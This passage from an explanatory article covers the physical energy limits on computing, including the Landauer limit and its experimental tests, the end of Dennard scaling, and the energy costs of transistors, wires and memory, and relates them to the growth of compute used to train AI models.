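# Energy limits on computing: the Landauer limit, parallel hardware, memristors and the growth of AI compute

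## Moore's law, energy per operation and the argument that growth must end

Physics and engineering limit how much calculation a machine can do with a given amount of energy. A computer turns practically all the electricity it draws into heat, so the same limits determine how much heat each calculation must give off. In the era of ENIAC, the vacuum-tube computer announced in 1946, one useful operation took about 100 joules. Modern chips for AI arithmetic need around a trillionth of a joule, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026).

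The energy used per operation cannot keep falling forever in conventional computers. Erasing one bit of information releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, however well engineers build the machine. Physicists call this minimum the Landauer limit, after Rolf Landauer, who derived it in 1961. Real transistors and wires face practical problems well above this limit, and the supply of electricity also constrains computing. Which of these limits stops progress first, and when, matters a good deal for artificial intelligence, because developers have improved AI systems in large part by using more computation.

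### Units and precision

A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by one metre. A watt is one joule per second, so a 300-watt chip uses 300 joules every second. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill, is 3.6 million joules. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does each second. Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, FLOP/J, which equals FLOP/s per watt. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation.

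Such a figure means little without the precision, the number of bits that the chip uses for each number. AI chips work at 16 bits (FP16), 8 bits (FP8) and increasingly 4 bits (FP4). A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its energy use grows roughly with the square of the precision. Under that rule, which Ho and colleagues adopt, a 4-bit operation uses about a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. A new chip can therefore show a large gain in FLOP/J without better transistors, because it uses fewer bits per number.

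### Three trends under one name

People use "Moore's law" for at least three trends: in transistors per chip, operations per joule and operations per dollar. For a long time the three moved together, so confusing them did little harm, but they have since diverged.

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, based his forecast for the number of components on a chip on cost. Adding components spreads the price of the chip over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip, so at any given time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore put that number at 50, observed that it had been doubling every year, and projected 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. *Implications of Historical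 Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) gives a doubling time of about 1.8 years for the transistors on a microprocessor between 1971 and 2006. The number of transistors passed 10 billion in 2020. Moore never stated the popular version of his law, that computing performance doubles every 18 months, though it fits the history of personal computers well.

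The second trend is Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. For machines with known performance and measured power, he and his colleagues divided the computations each could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. This measure of efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. The trend is older than the microchip. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years among vacuum-tube machines, up to 1958, as designers moved to smaller tubes and lower currents. The trend has also slowed. Koomey went back to the data in 2016 in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. At that rate, efficiency grows about 14-fold in a decade, compared with about 80-fold when it doubles every 1.57 years.

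The trend in operations per dollar is harder to track, and it depends on what one counts. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 essay on hardware and AI, reports that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011. By Moore's own criterion of price, his law therefore ended more than a decade ago, although the number of transistors on the best chips kept rising. The price of an operation can still fall if designers get more operations out of each transistor. Google's third-generation TPU, a chip built only for machine learning, had two to four times the FLOP/s of Nvidia's V100 despite being made with an older manufacturing process. Electricity is a small part of the cost of computation, as Ho and colleagues note, so a chip can become much cheaper to use without becoming much more energy-efficient, and the reverse.

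### Dennard scaling and why clock speeds stopped rising

The trends continued together for about thirty years because of the way transistors scale. In CMOS, the technology used in nearly all digital chips, a transistor is a switch controlled by a voltage. Each switching operation charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, C, and takes energy proportional to C × V², where V is the supply voltage. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed that dividing every dimension of the transistor and every voltage by the same factor κ also divides the capacitance by κ, so the energy per switching operation falls by a factor of κ³. The transistor also switches κ times faster and takes up 1/κ² of the area. These changes cancel, so a square millimetre of chip holds more transistors, each switching more often, but gives off the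 same heat as before.

A typical generation of chips had a κ of about 1.4. The table shows the effects of such a step when the voltage shrinks along with the transistor and when the voltage stays constant.

| Change per generation (κ ≈ 1.4) | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
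| Heat per square millimetre at full speed | unchanged | × 2 |

The industry moved from the middle column to the right-hand one in the early 2000s. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, but some current leaks through below it because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that this leakage rises about tenfold each time the threshold drops by 100 millivolts. Leakage was negligible at the old thresholds of around 800 millivolts. After several generations of shrinking, it made up a significant share of a chip's power, and engineers could not lower the threshold much further. They could not lower the supply voltage much either, since a transistor slows down as the supply approaches the threshold. Dennard and his colleagues had noted in 1974 that the transistor's behaviour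 below the threshold does not scale.

A processor's clock sets how many times a second its circuits can switch, so with the voltage no longer falling, a faster clock meant a hotter chip. Designers had already raised clock speeds faster than better transistors alone would have allowed, and Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that power density had risen 30-fold in the process. With the effect of better transistors removed, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than its i486 but drew 23 times the power. High-end processors had reached roughly 130 watts per chip, which the National Research Council gives as the limit of air cooling.

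Clock speeds, which had climbed from a few megahertz to 3 or 4 gigahertz, have hardly changed since. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2005, while Koomey dates it to about 2000. The dates differ mostly because of how the end is defined, since voltages stopped falling earlier in the fastest processors than in other chips, and heat took a few years to become the main constraint. Each new generation of smaller transistors still saved energy after that, but less than before.

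### Power, efficiency and time

A single identity connects all this to the amount of computing that anyone can do:

operations done = power × FLOP/J × time

The units confirm the identity, since joules per second times operations per joule times seconds leaves operations. An H100 drawing its rated 700 watts at 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day. Real workloads fall short of this because chips spend some time waiting for data. Constantin estimates that AI training achieves 30 to 75 percent of peak speed, so the identity should use the achieved efficiency rather than the data sheet figure.

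Growth can come from any of the three factors. A developer can buy more efficient chips, draw more power by running more chips, or run the computation for longer. A floor on the energy per operation caps only the efficiency.

According to the research group Epoch AI, the computation used to train the largest AI models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, as chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer training for about a third and faster chips for about a quarter. Improved efficiency accounts for less than that quarter, because a chip can also gain speed by drawing more power. The V100 of 2017 drew 300 watts, less than half as much as the H100.

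Training time will not keep growing at that pace. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. It estimates that the longest runs will reach that length around 2027. Power has more room to grow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026.

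### The argument from the Landauer limit

In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers that switch with electrons could become 10¹¹ times more efficient than those of the day. Koomey and colleagues calculated that efficiency had improved by a factor of 40,000 by 2009, which left a factor of 2.5 million. That is about 21 doublings, which would take until the early 2040s at the historical pace.

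The simplest version of the argument dates from November 2020 and gives nearly the same date by a different method. Over eight decades, the energy efficiency of computers had improved by 15 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10¹⁵). In the most advanced chips of 2020, switching a transistor once took about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 1,175 times the Landauer limit. That left room for only three more orders of magnitude of improvement. At a constant electricity price, a computation that used 1,000 dollars of electricity might one day cost 1 dollar, but never much less. If transistors kept shrinking at the pace of the time, they would reach the limit in about 20 years.

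Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year, on V100 chips would have cost about 5 million dollars at market prices. Electricity made up about 350,000 dollars of that, or 3.5 million kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. Computers at the Landauer limit could do about a thousand times as much for the same energy, enough for a GPT-4 and perhaps a GPT-5. By this argument, developers would then need better algorithms or a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If algorithms did not improve as fast as hardware had, progress would slow into another "AI winter", a period in which AI research stalls and loses its funding.

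The conclusion depends on six steps:

1. The Landauer limit applies to the computers that people will be using. It covers operations that erase information, so a machine that computed in reversible steps would fall outside it.

2. Transistors can get all the way down to the limit, and nothing else on the chip uses a significant amount of energy. If wires and other losses take a share, the floor is higher and the end comes sooner. The 2020 argument allowed for this with an alternative date, 10 years away instead of 20.

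3. The room left for a single switch is also the room left for a whole operation. One FLOP takes a great many switches: a 16-bit operation on an H100 uses about 250 million times the Landauer limit. The factor of 1,175 carries over to FLOP/J only if designers can't do the same arithmetic with fewer switches.

4. Efficiency keeps improving at a steady rate until it reaches the floor. A factor of 1,175 is slightly more than ten doublings, so 20 years implies one every two years. With Koomey's original 1.57 years the gap closes in 16 years, and with his later figure of 2.6 years it takes more than 26.

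5. Once efficiency stops rising, more power and longer runs cannot make up for it, either because the electricity is not there or because nobody will pay for it.

6. AI improves mainly because developers use more computation, and better algorithms would not fill the gap.

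## The Landauer limit: why erasing a bit costs energy

That argument rests on the Landauer limit, which comes from a simple model of a memory. The model is a box containing a single gas particle, with a partition down the middle. The particle represents 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. The box stands in a room at a fixed temperature T, and the particle exchanges energy with the walls. Erasing the bit means moving the particle to the left half, using the same steps whichever half it started in.

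### One particle in a divided box

Entropy depends on the number of microscopic arrangements, Ω, that a system could be in. When all of them are equally likely, the entropy is

S = k_B ln Ω

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before the reset, the particle could be anywhere in the box. Afterwards it can only be in the left half, so Ω has halved and the memory's entropy has fallen by k_B ln 2. The size of the box makes no difference.

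A piston can do the job in three steps:

1. Take out the partition, so that the particle wanders through the whole box.
2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until it reaches the middle.
3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston.

The particle presses on the piston with an average pressure of k_B T/V, where V is the volume open to it. Adding up pressure times change in volume as V shrinks to half gives the work the piston does, k_B T ln 2. The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, which stays the same, so all of the work goes into the room as heat.

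A cleverer mechanism cannot do better on average. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings does not fall. The memory has lost k_B ln 2, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

Q ≥ k_B T ln 2

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, apply the same reasoning beyond the box to any memory with two equally likely states, whose entropy is k_B ln 2 before the reset and zero after it. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At this limit, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

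### Why cooling the computer does not help

Cooling a computer does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit, even though the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature. Erasing a bit at temperature T_cold releases at least Q = k_B T_cold ln 2 of heat, which a refrigerator must pump out into the warm room. Even an ideal refrigerator needs work of Q × (T_room/T_cold − 1) to do this. Adding the original heat Q gives a total of Q × T_room/T_cold. T_cold cancels out, leaving k_B T_room ln 2, which is the limit at room temperature.

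| Temperature of the memory | Limit per bit (J) | Least work for cooling (J) | Total (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 K (a hot chip) | 3.35 × 10⁻²¹ | none | 3.35 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 300 K (a warm room) | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ | none | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 77 K (liquid nitrogen) | 0.74 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.13 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 4 K (liquid helium) | 0.04 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.83 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ |

Real refrigerators need more work than ideal ones, so cooling raises the total energy needed. It may still be worthwhile, for example because some materials lose their electrical resistance in the cold. Only a colder place to put the heat, such as deep space, would lower the limit itself.

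### What counts as erasure

The limit applies to logically irreversible operations, meaning those whose output does not determine the input. Resetting a bit is irreversible, and so are most of the gates in a processor. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. With random inputs, the input carries two bits of information and the output only 0.81, so the gate loses 1.19 bits. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, loses exactly one bit. Overwriting an unknown value is also irreversible, because the old value is lost.

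Other operations lose no information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so a second NOT gate undoes it. Moving a bit is also reversible, and so is copying one into a blank cell, because the original and its copy together have only two possible states, as many as the original alone. The Landauer limit doesn't apply to these operations, and experiments support this. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which charge passed through a resistor without loss of information and gave off much less heat than k_B T ln 2. A review, *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, reports a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 k_B T that dissipated only 0.01 k_B T.

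### The experimental tests

For fifty years nobody could test the limit, because 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat to measure directly. Physicists then learned to calculate the heat from the path of a single particle and the forces acting on it. Bérut and colleagues used this method for the first test, in 2012. Their memory was a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second, creating two wells about a micrometre apart and holding the bead in one of them. At full laser power the barrier between the wells was more than 8 k_B T high, so the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to jump across by itself.

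To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier to 2.2 k_B T and moved the water sideways, so that drag pushed the bead towards the chosen well. After 5 to 40 seconds of pushing, they raised the barrier again. They repeated each version a few hundred times. The average heat fell as the push became slower, and a fitted curve gave 0.72 k_B T for an infinitely slow push, compared with the theoretical 0.693 k_B T. The limit holds only for the average, and in some runs the bead released less heat than the limit or even absorbed heat, because random kicks from the water carried it the right way.

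This first test had weaknesses. At most about 95 percent of the runs ended in the right well, and the average covers only those runs. The experimenters also did not measure the heat from raising and lowering the barrier, but estimated it from simulations at about a tenth of the limit.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, removed most of these doubts. A camera tracked a 200-nanometre fluorescent particle, and every 10 milliseconds a computer applied a voltage that pushed the particle as if it sat in a double well of the chosen shape. The experimenters could therefore make the barrier as high as they liked, and chose 13 k_B T, enough for complete erasure. The work approached 0.71 ± 0.03 k_B T for slow cycles. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells, so the particle ended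 up on either side at random. No information was lost in that case, and the work approached 0.05 ± 0.03 k_B T. The control is the best evidence that the heat comes from erasing the bit and not merely from handling it.

Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, tested the limit on a system closer to a computer than a bead in water, an array of nickel-iron magnets less than 100 nanometres across. Each magnet contained more than 10,000 atomic spins but behaved as a single bit that pointed up or down. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions, and another set every magnet to 1. Five runs at 300 kelvin gave an average of 6.09 ± 1.43 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, about twice the limit, and a separate set of runs gave 4.2 ± 0.9 × 10⁻²¹. The researchers attributed the excess mainly to magnets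 misaligned by about one degree. The error bars are too wide to confirm the factor ln 2, but the result shows that a solid-state memory can erase a bit using within a factor of about two of the minimum energy.

Quantum systems need a more general statement, because a memory can become correlated with its surroundings in ways that the box model leaves out. David Reeb and Michael Wolf derived one, which Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, present as an equation:

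Q/(k_B T) = ΔS + I + D

Here ΔS is the entropy that the memory loses, in units of k_B, I is the correlation between the memory and its surroundings at the end, and D measures how far the surroundings have moved from equilibrium. Neither I nor D can be negative, so erasing one full bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, as before. Some theorists have reported violations in quantum systems that start out with correlations, but the bound holds once the calculation includes those correlations.

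*Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) tested the quantum version with one trapped calcium ion. Two internal energy levels of the ion served as the bit, and its vibration served as the surroundings. *Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage* (2017) used a crystal of magnetic molecules that came close to the limit while still working fast, because their magnetisation can tunnel through the barrier. In the largest quantum test so far, *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2024), Aimet, Tajik and colleagues split two coupled clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms and followed them for up to 65 milliseconds, treating one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its surroundings. The measured entropy, energy and correlations agreed with theory, which supports the general equation. But the experiment didn't use a bit,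 so it adds little to what the feedback trap had already shown about the energy needed to erase one.

### Norton's objection

The philosopher of science John Norton has disputed Landauer's principle since the 1990s, at first with John Earman. They challenged its most famous use, which is to explain why Maxwell's demon cannot violate the second law of thermodynamics. The demon is an imaginary being that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a small door so that the fast ones collect on one side, creating a temperature difference without doing any work. In 1982 Charles Bennett of IBM argued that the demon could observe the molecules without dissipating energy but would eventually have to erase its memory, and that the heat released by erasure cancels its gain.

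Earman and Norton replied that the limit itself comes from the second law. Chattopadhyay and colleagues summarise the point as making the limit either unnecessary or insufficient. If the demon obeys the second law, the limit isn't needed to rule it out, and if the demon doesn't, the limit doesn't apply to it. This is a serious objection to using the limit against the demon, but it matters much less for chips, which obey the second law and therefore the limit. Reeb and Wolf also derive the limit without the second law, though they assume that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium.

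Norton's other criticisms concern the derivation. A memory that holds data is definitely either 0 or 1, so its particle stays on one side of the box until someone removes the partition. On this view, the extra entropy comes from that careless step, not from erasure. Defenders answer that the reset has to work without knowing which value is there. The laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so if the memory ends up the same in both cases, the difference must survive in the surroundings. In the bead experiment, for example, Bérut and colleagues knew where each run started, but their procedure didn't use that knowledge. Anyone who knows the value can reset the bit without dissipating heat, but that knowledge is itself a record that takes up memory somewhere.

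Norton has also argued that thermal fluctuations disrupt every process on the scale of molecules, including reversible ones. By his estimate, making a single step finish with odds of 20 to 1 creates entropy of k_B ln 20, or about 3 k_B, more than four times the k_B ln 2 of erasure. The control in the feedback trap took close to zero work, but it doesn't refute Norton, because Jun and colleagues counted only the work done on the particle and deliberately left out the computer, the camera and the light. Hong and colleagues likewise left out their electromagnets. Whether a complete machine could run its reversible steps with almost no energy loss is still an open question in practice. If Norton is right, the true minimum energy for ordinary computers is above the Landauer limit.

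### The cost of speed

All the tests with beads and particles approached the limit only by going slowly. A piston that moves fast compresses the particle before it can shed its heat, so the particle pushes back harder and the work rises. For memories in which friction dominates, such as a bead in water, the least average work to erase a bit in a time τ is

W = k_B T (ln 2 + B/τ)

provided that the memory ends in equilibrium. As Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, explain, B is comparable to the time that a particle needs to drift from the 0 position to the 1 position by random motion. It is therefore a property of the device. For the 2012 bead, B was about 8 seconds, so erasing a bit in 12 seconds took twice the limit.

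Barros and colleagues measured a memory made from a tiny beam that vibrates 1,090 times a second in air. Its B is about 4 milliseconds, so it can erase a bit in about 6 milliseconds with twice the Landauer limit of work, some 2,000 times faster than the bead. The formula fails for erasures shorter than about 2 milliseconds, the time the beam takes to settle. Heat cannot escape during such a fast erasure, so the beam's effective temperature doubles, and the minimum work rises from 0.69 k_B T to 1 k_B T plus a term for the beam's motion. The work then grows more slowly with speed than the formula implies. A control sequence found by machine learning erased a bit within a single swing using a quarter of the work that a simple sequence needed. The extra work needed for fast erasure thus varies by device, and is lower in smaller and faster ones.

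### The cost of reliability

Low error rates are more expensive. This does not show in the limit itself. If an erasure succeeds with probability p, the bound becomes

Q ≥ k_B T [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The minimum is only 0.19 k_B T at p = 0.8, rising to 0.64 k_B T at p = 0.99 and the full 0.69 k_B T for perfect erasure. Going from 99% reliability to perfect erasure therefore seems to require little extra energy.

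The expense comes from the barrier between 0 and 1. Thermal noise carries a bit over a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/k_B T), so an error rate of ε needs a barrier of about

E = k_B T ln(1/ε)

Limiting errors to one in 10¹⁵ operations requires an energy barrier between 0 and 1 of about 35 k_B T, or 50 times the Landauer limit. Each further tenfold improvement in reliability adds only 2.3 k_B T. The bead experiments recovered most of this energy by raising and lowering the barriers slowly, but ordinary logic circuits dissipate it each time they switch.

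Memory chips show the same effect. A cell of DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores a bit as a number of electrons on a capacitor, and a transistor controls their flow. For *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), Shimizu, Chida and colleagues built a silicon cell in which they could count single electrons, and erased it 1,998 times at room temperature. The heat released stayed above the Landauer limit even when they gave the charge enough time to settle, and the excess grew as the error rate fell.

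The reason is the shape of the cell's energy landscape. A bead held between two laser spots has two energy wells, one for each bit value. A capacitor has only one, and changing the voltage moves it. When an erasure begins, the capacitor's charge sits to one side of the well, at 0 or at 1, and slides down to the middle. This slide wastes energy no matter how slowly the rest of the erasure is done.

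Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure*, worked out how much. The answer depends on the ratio

κ = e²/(2 C k_B T)

which compares the energy of one extra electron on the capacitor with the thermal energy; e is the electron's charge and C the capacitance. When κ is small, the cell holds its bit as a spread of many electrons, and the heat is

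Q = ½ k_B T z²

where z is the number of standard deviations between each value and the dividing line between 0 and 1. An error rate of one in a thousand needs z = 3.1 and 4.8 k_B T of heat. One in 10¹⁵ needs z = 7.9 and about 32 k_B T, close to the figure from the barrier formula. When κ is large, only two charge states remain, zero electrons or one, and the cell can reach the Landauer limit.

With a κ of about 4, the cell would come close to the limit if 2.6 percent of erasures were allowed to fail. Reaching that κ would require cooling the experimental cell below about 25 kelvin or reducing its capacitance below 10⁻¹⁸ farads. But a single-electron bit gives a very faint signal, and the analysis leaves out the energy needed to read it.

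Working memory chips operate much further from the limit because they use higher voltages. In Chen and Limmer's model (*Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, 2026), the usual method of dropping the voltage at once wastes an average of CV²/4 per bit. With their very small capacitor (C) and a supply voltage (V) of about one volt, that is 4,000 k_B T. Lowering the voltage gradually wastes less, but this only helps up to a point in SRAM, the faster memory inside processors, because an SRAM cell constantly draws current to hold its bit. If erasing a bit over a time τ wastes a/τ through haste and the holding current uses P × τ, the total is smallest at τ = √(a/P), and erasing more slowly than that uses more energy.

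### From erased bits to FLOP/J

To compare the limit with the efficiency of AI chips, one needs to know how many bits an operation erases. If the number is n, the ceiling is

FLOP/J = 1/(n k_B T ln 2)

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publishers call a rough research note, estimates that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits. The operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which loses 8 bits, and the estimate includes a little more for intermediate steps. At the Landauer limit, this allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Chips at the time reached about 10¹³ FLOP/J, so efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 3 million (6.5 orders of magnitude).

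Ten bits is an optimistic assumption. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates and about 56 small adders, each of which loses about 1.2 bits if its inputs are random. In ordinary logic, every gate discards this information, so the total is close to 150 bits. The ceiling then drops to about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J and the room for improvement to 5.4 orders of magnitude. Erasing only 10 bits would require doing nearly all the intermediate steps reversibly, which conventional chips do not do.

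### Three orders of magnitude or six

According to the 2020 argument, there was room for only three orders of magnitude of improvement. Jun and colleagues similarly put the energy of the most efficient switching operations at about 1,000 k_B T in 2014. These figures are compatible with Forethought's because they describe a single transistor switching once, while Forethought's describes a complete multiplication or addition.

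These figures are closely consistent. At 10¹³ FLOP/J, an operation uses 10⁻¹³ joules. Switching a transistor took 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules in 2020, so one operation uses as much energy as about 30,000 switches. Forethought counts only 10 erased bits per operation, so each erased bit uses as much energy as about 3,000 switches. One switch uses 1,175 times the Landauer limit, which puts the energy per erased bit at about 3.5 million times the limit, or 6.5 orders of magnitude above it.

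| Assumption | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Room above 10¹³ FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| As much switching per operation as now, each switch at the Landauer limit | 10¹⁶ | 3 orders of magnitude |
| Every gate in the multiplier erases its own bits, about 150 in all | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 5.4 orders of magnitude |
| Only 10 bits erased per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 orders of magnitude |

So the additional three and a half orders of magnitude exist, but better transistors alone cannot deliver them. Designers would have to do the same arithmetic with far less switching and use far less energy in the rest of the chip. According to Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, the wires and the amplifiers along them took 30 to 60 percent of a conventional chip's energy. Even the lower figure of three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,175, is optimistic because it assumes that a switch can work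 at the Landauer limit. A switch that dissipates its energy every time and makes one error in 10¹⁵ needs about 50 times as much energy, which reduces the factor to about 24.

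## Why transistors and wires stop far above the Landauer limit

In real chips, switching one logic gate takes at least 17,000 times the Landauer limit, and fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes over a billion times the limit. Much of this energy goes into charging and discharging wires. Moving a bit along a wire doesn't erase any information, so the Landauer limit does not explain that energy use.

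### Where the energy goes

In a digital chip, a wire at zero volts represents 0 and a wire at the supply voltage V represents 1. To turn a 0 into a 1, a transistor connects the wire to the supply. A charge of CV flows in, where C is the capacitance of the wire and of the transistors at its far end, and the supply delivers CV × V = CV² of energy. Half of that energy is stored on the wire, and the other half turns into heat on the way. When the wire goes back to 0, the stored half turns into heat as well. Each change of value therefore releases ½CV² of heat, and a full cycle releases CV². The transistor's resistance affects how long the charging takes but not how much heat it releases.

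An on-chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and Ho and colleagues found that industry figures for this hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Thinner wires do not reduce the capacitance much, because neighbouring wires are also closer on a denser chip. At 0.8 volts, changing the value of a one-centimetre wire takes ½ × 2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.8² = 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Smaller transistors have reduced the energy needed for logic without doing the same for communication over a given distance.

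A picojoule (pJ) is 10⁻¹² joules, a femtojoule (fJ) is 10⁻¹⁵ joules and an attojoule (aJ) is 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The table uses figures from Miller (2016), *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications*, some of which were projections for 2017.

| Operation | Energy per bit | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one electron through 1 volt | 0.16 aJ | 56 |
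| Switching one logic gate | 50 aJ to 3 fJ | 17,000 to 1 million |
| Charging a DRAM memory cell | 10 fJ | 3.5 million |
| 64-bit floating-point operation, per bit | 100 fJ | 35 million |
| Sending a bit 10 mm across a chip | 600 fJ | 210 million |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 1 to 20 pJ | 350 million to 7 billion |
| Reading a bit from external DRAM | 5 pJ | 1.7 billion |

The floating-point row gives the energy per bit. The whole 64-bit operation takes about 6.5 pJ, which Miller divides by 64 to compare it with the other rows.

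The gate figure is higher than the 3.4 aJ per switch in the 2020 argument because the latter is for a bare transistor. A logic gate contains several transistors, has its own wiring and must drive the inputs of other gates. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, estimate that these additions multiply the energy of a minimal transistor by 30 to 40. If the transistor uses about 5 aJ, the total is 150 to 200 aJ. Miller quotes a similar projection of 200 aJ for a logic operation in a well-optimised processor.

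Moving data takes more energy than processing it. At 5 pJ per bit, fetching a 16-bit number from external memory takes 80 pJ, while a 16-bit operation on an H100 takes 0.7 pJ. Unless the chip uses each number more than a hundred times after fetching it, the fetching takes more energy than the arithmetic. Within ordinary processors, control circuits and small local memories also use more energy than the arithmetic. Google's TPU avoids much of this energy use with a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. According to Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, the grid reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold.

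Transistors also leak current when they aren't switching. Ho and colleagues calculate that a leakage of 10 nanoamps per transistor, typical of older flat designs, would waste 520 watts in a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors. Manufacturers avoided this by adopting the FinFET, a transistor with a thin upright channel that the gate can shut off more completely. At the lowest leakage Ho and colleagues cite for a FinFET of roughly the 10-nanometre generation, the same chip would waste about a hundredth of a watt. Chips built for speed use leakier transistors than that, but charging and discharging still take most of the power. Power is also lost when both halves of a logic gate briefly conduct during a switch, an effect Ho and colleagues put at no more than a factor of 1.5.

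### Why the supply voltage is hard to lower

Because the energy depends on V², halving the voltage would save three quarters of it. The obstacle is leakage, which stopped voltages from falling in the early 2000s. The number of electrons that leak across a transistor's energy barrier falls exponentially with the height of the barrier, so lowering the gate voltage by V multiplies the current by e^(−eV/k_BT). Cutting the current tenfold therefore takes at least

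(k_B T/e) × ln 10 = 25.9 mV × 2.30 ≈ 60 mV

at 300 kelvin. Engineers call this the 60 millivolts per decade rule. It follows from the thermal energies of electrons, so no improvement in manufacturing can beat it in a transistor that works by raising a barrier.

The rule limits the difference between a transistor's "on" and "off" currents. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum supply voltage for a CMOS gate, the current changes by a factor of only 10^(36/60), or about 4. Ho and colleagues judge that the error correction needed at that level would cancel the energy savings. At somewhat higher voltages, circuits work but are slow, so idle transistors leak for longer while the active ones finish. Zhai and colleagues found the total energy of a 16 × 16-bit multiplier was lowest near 0.2 volts. Other researchers put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts needed to limit leakage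 and another 0.3 to deliver enough current.

| Supply voltage | What sets it | Energy per charge, relative to 0.7 V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | Chips of the early 2020s | 1 |
| 0.5 V | Low leakage and enough current | about 1/2 |
| 0.2 V | Lowest total energy, at low speed | about 1/12 |
| 0.036 V | Gates barely tell 0 from 1 | about 1/380 |

Noise is a separate difficulty. At 1 volt, 10 aJ corresponds to only about 60 electrons, and Miller warns that random variation becomes a serious problem well below that energy. Designers could build reliable systems from unreliable parts, but today's digital chips don't work that way.

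### The model of Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu

Ho and colleagues combined these constraints to estimate the highest efficiency that CMOS could ever reach. They considered 4-bit operations, because low precision uses the least energy, and added up the two main costs:

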